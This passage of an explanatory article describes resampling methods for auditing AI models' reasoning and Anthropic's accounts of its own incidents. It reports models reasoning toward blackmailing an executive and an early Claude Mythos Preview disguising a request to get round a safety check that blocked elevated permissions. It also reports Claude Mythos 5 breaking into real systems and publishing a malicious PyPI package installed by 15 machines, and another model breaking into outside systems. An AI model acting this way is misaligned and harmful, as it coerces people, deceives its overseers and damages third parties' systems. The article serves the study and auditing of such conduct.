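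To test this, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four open models. For every sentence, they restarted the model just before it and generated 100 continuations. They then compared what happened when the original sentence was present with what happened when the model wrote something with a different meaning:

importance = the sum, over all outcomes, of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*)

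Here *p* is an outcome's share of the runs with the original sentence, and *q* is its share of the runs without that sentence. Suppose a model blackmails the executive in 60% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. If the rate without the sentence were 57%, the importance would be only about 0.002.

Deleting a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore resampled each time the idea came back and counted the attempts needed to remove it. Statements about survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other kind of sentence. In runs where they never returned, their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more.

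Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival probably served as justifications. They add that this is not definitive, because they studied only the text, and something inside the network might play the causal role that the sentences did not. They also tested only a few scenarios. Still, no one could have told a cause from a justification by reading a single transcript, however carefully.

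The same approach can reveal the influence of something the reasoning never mentions. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model longer and longer parts of this reasoning to continue. The more of it the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small steps, so an auditor looking for one false statement might not have found any.

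The way an auditor edits the reasoning also matters. Sentences the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped. An auditor who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

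For these experiments, the auditor must be able to have the model continue from a text the auditor chooses, but doesn't need bitwise replay or access to activations. The experiments also take a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, 50 sentences of reasoning need 5,000 continuations, so the method is better suited to investigating a known incident than to monitoring every conversation.

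### What developers have learned from their own incidents

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes what researchers found in the model's activations. In one episode, a safety check blocked an early version of the model from starting a program with extra permissions. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. During this and similar episodes, features linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was aware of its deception, even where its written reasoning left this unclear.

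Anthropic was more cautious in a later assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that programmers install most Python software from, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded from such statements that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that claim after rerunning parts of the transcripts.

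In one test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. It could therefore recognise evidence of real systems, but something about the context had changed how it interpreted that evidence.

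The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as before. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

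The model's own earlier actions seem to have had more influence. The researchers inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Reading the activations was much less conclusive. One tool turns activations into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 points (19%) where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description indicated that they were real. This could be a sign of unspoken doubt, but such tools sometimes produce false descriptions. Anthropic calls the evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. We still don't know whether Mythos 5 in any sense knew that the systems were real.

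Another incident became less reassuring when Anthropic reran it. An internal research model had broken into several outside systems, then recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions less than half the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, so the model might have stopped eventually or carried on indefinitely.

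The reruns have weaknesses too. The longer ones used another Claude model to simulate the outside systems, and they began partway through a transcript that might already contain harmful actions. AI models classified most of the results. Classification errors should affect runs with and without an edit in much the same way, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual percentages.

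Before release, Anthropic had the weights of all these models and could have rerun any conversation, yet its tests did not reveal misbehavior this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that combined having no permitted solution with conflicting evidence about whether the systems were real. With so many possible inputs, it will have missed other combinations. It also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single cause.

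METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to further transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can check how the company interpreted it. To repeat the resampling, they would also need to be able to run the model from a chosen point in the transcript.
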